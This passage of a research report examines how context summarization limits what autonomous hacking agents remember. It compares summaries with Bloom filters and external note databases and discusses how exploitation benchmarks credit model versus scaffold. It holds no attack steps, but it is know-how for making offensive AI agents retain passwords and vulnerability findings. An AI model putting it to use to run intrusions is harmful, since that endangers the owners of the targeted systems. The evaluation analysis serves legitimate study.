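A freely written summary can sometimes be much shorter than a selection of original passages. Suppose an agent needs to record exactly which of a network's 1,024 machines it has visited, and the machines' names are already known. A summary can use one yes-or-no bit per machine, or 1,024 bits. A method that can only keep or delete the original entries, at 10 bits each, needs up to 10,240 bits.

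Tirmazi and colleagues tested how close a real system comes to these limits with the 15,000 web addresses. They compacted the list with Anthropic's service, running Opus 4.8, and told it that later questions would only be about whether a particular address was on the list. The summaries were about 14,000 bits long, or roughly 1,800 characters. In three trials with 200 questions each, the error rates were 50.5%, 53.5% and 55.5%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

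The summaries described the kinds of addresses on the list instead of recording which ones were there. A Bloom filter, a standard data structure for this task, would have done better in the same space. Its expected error rate for this test, in which half the addresses were not on the list, is

½*e*^(−(ln 2)²*B*/*N*)

where *B* is the size in bits and *N* the number of addresses. With 14,300 bits and 15,000 addresses, this comes to about 32%. The best possible method of this kind would still be wrong about 26% of the time, so most of the remaining error comes from how short the summary was. The researchers tested only one service with one model, and they warn that other models or prompts may give different results.

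An agent's most valuable findings need far less space than the list of addresses. Thirty passwords of 16 characters each take up 480 characters, so if a summary loses them, the cause is how the model selected what to include, not a mathematical limit. A record of thousands of failed attempts is much closer in size to the list of addresses. Agents that work by broad trial and error produce more of these records than agents that take small, precise actions, so they may depend more on storage outside the context. Tirmazi and colleagues didn't test this, and their study includes no exploitation tasks.

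### Notes outside the context

The simplest protection is to save findings in a file or database. Compaction doesn't change a file, so a password the agent saved correctly is still correct after 24 compactions. The agent's context still has to mention the file, and the agent has to open it at the right time and keep it up to date.

Designers of hacking agents have tried to automate this. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* identifies forgetting in long contexts as a primary cause of the failures that better tools don't fix. Its agent stores facts in a separate database, along with when each was discovered and where it fits in the attack. At each step, the scaffold gives the model the actions that led to the current point, the facts about the current target, and short summaries of other approaches. It starts compressing less relevant text as the context approaches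 40% of the window, and above 70% it removes older history but keeps the findings.

The recorded times could help with outdated information, because the agent can see which of two conflicting facts is newer. But a database can also preserve a mistake. If the agent wrongly records that a password doesn't work, every later step may rely on that entry. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* describes a related problem in ordinary context windows, where losing an early clue leads to wrong decisions that affect later reasoning.

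Wang and colleagues provide the best measurements of keeping notes separate from the summary, though they did not measure this in attacks. They had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, read each user message and copy any lasting rule into a list, which the scaffold added after every summary. The list captured 90% to 95% of the rules, depending on the type of history. Asking for the rules in the summary prompt was much less effective. In the chats, it raised the share of rules that survived from 1% to 25% with gpt-oss-120b and from 3% to 38% with Qwen3.

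A separate list is especially useful in long sessions because its losses don't build up with each compaction. If a rule has a 93% chance of getting onto the list and nothing changes the list afterward, it has the same 93% chance of being there after 24 compactions. A summary that has a 95% chance of keeping the rule at each compaction has only a 29% chance of keeping it through all 24.

The method would need changes before it could record vulnerabilities. It reads only the user's messages, while almost everything a hacking agent learns comes from the results of its commands. Recognizing a useful finding in thousands of lines of output is also harder than recognizing an instruction.

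### Crediting the model or the scaffold

The main exploitation tests (AISI's ranges, ExploitBench, ExploitGym and XBOW's comparisons) score how far an attack gets or what it finds, and don't rank the leading models by how well they retain vulnerability details. Forgetting therefore affects the results only when it stops the agent from making progress. A model that loses a password and finds it again gets the same score as one that never lost it, although it uses more tokens.

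Older accounts describe this behaviour but don't measure it. In its 2025 evaluation of Claude 4, Irregular reported that Opus 4 could complete attacks that required remembering and building on earlier discoveries. It also found that the Claude 4 models could lose track of their original goals after small setbacks and needed extensive scaffolding to follow a long plan. Those models are several generations old, so the observations are useful only as history.

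A completed long run is better evidence, because the agent must have had the necessary information when it needed it. GPT-6.2 Astra finished 12 out of 12 runs on Zero Energy. Suppose each run included 17 compactions and depended on one early fact. At the rate in the earlier illustration, 17 compactions correspond to about 71 million tokens, slightly less than the model's median run used. If the agent kept or recovered the fact only 95% of the time at each compaction, it would finish all 12 runs about once in 35,000 tries. To have even a 5% chance of finishing all 12, it would have to keep or recover the fact at least 98.5% of the time at each compaction.

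If an agent succeeds in a session that outgrows the context window, either the model and scaffold together kept enough information or the agent could replace what it lost. Success alone doesn't show which was responsible. The model may have written excellent summaries, or the scaffold may have saved the important results in files. The agent may also have rediscovered a lost password, which would be visible in the transcript as repeated work. Some successful routes may require little memory.

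Wang and colleagues' tests of summaries show how hard it is to separate a model's ability to summarize from the effect of the scaffold's prompt. With the same general prompt, GPT-5.4-mini kept far more rules than the open-weight models, though under somewhat different conditions. But changing only its prompt raised the share it kept in research histories from 26% to 98% and lowered the share in chats from 28% to 7%. To compare models fairly, an evaluator could give each one the same unfinished attack to summarize, with the same prompt, and check the summaries against a list of known findings. Repeating the test with a second prompt would show whether the ranking depends on the prompt.
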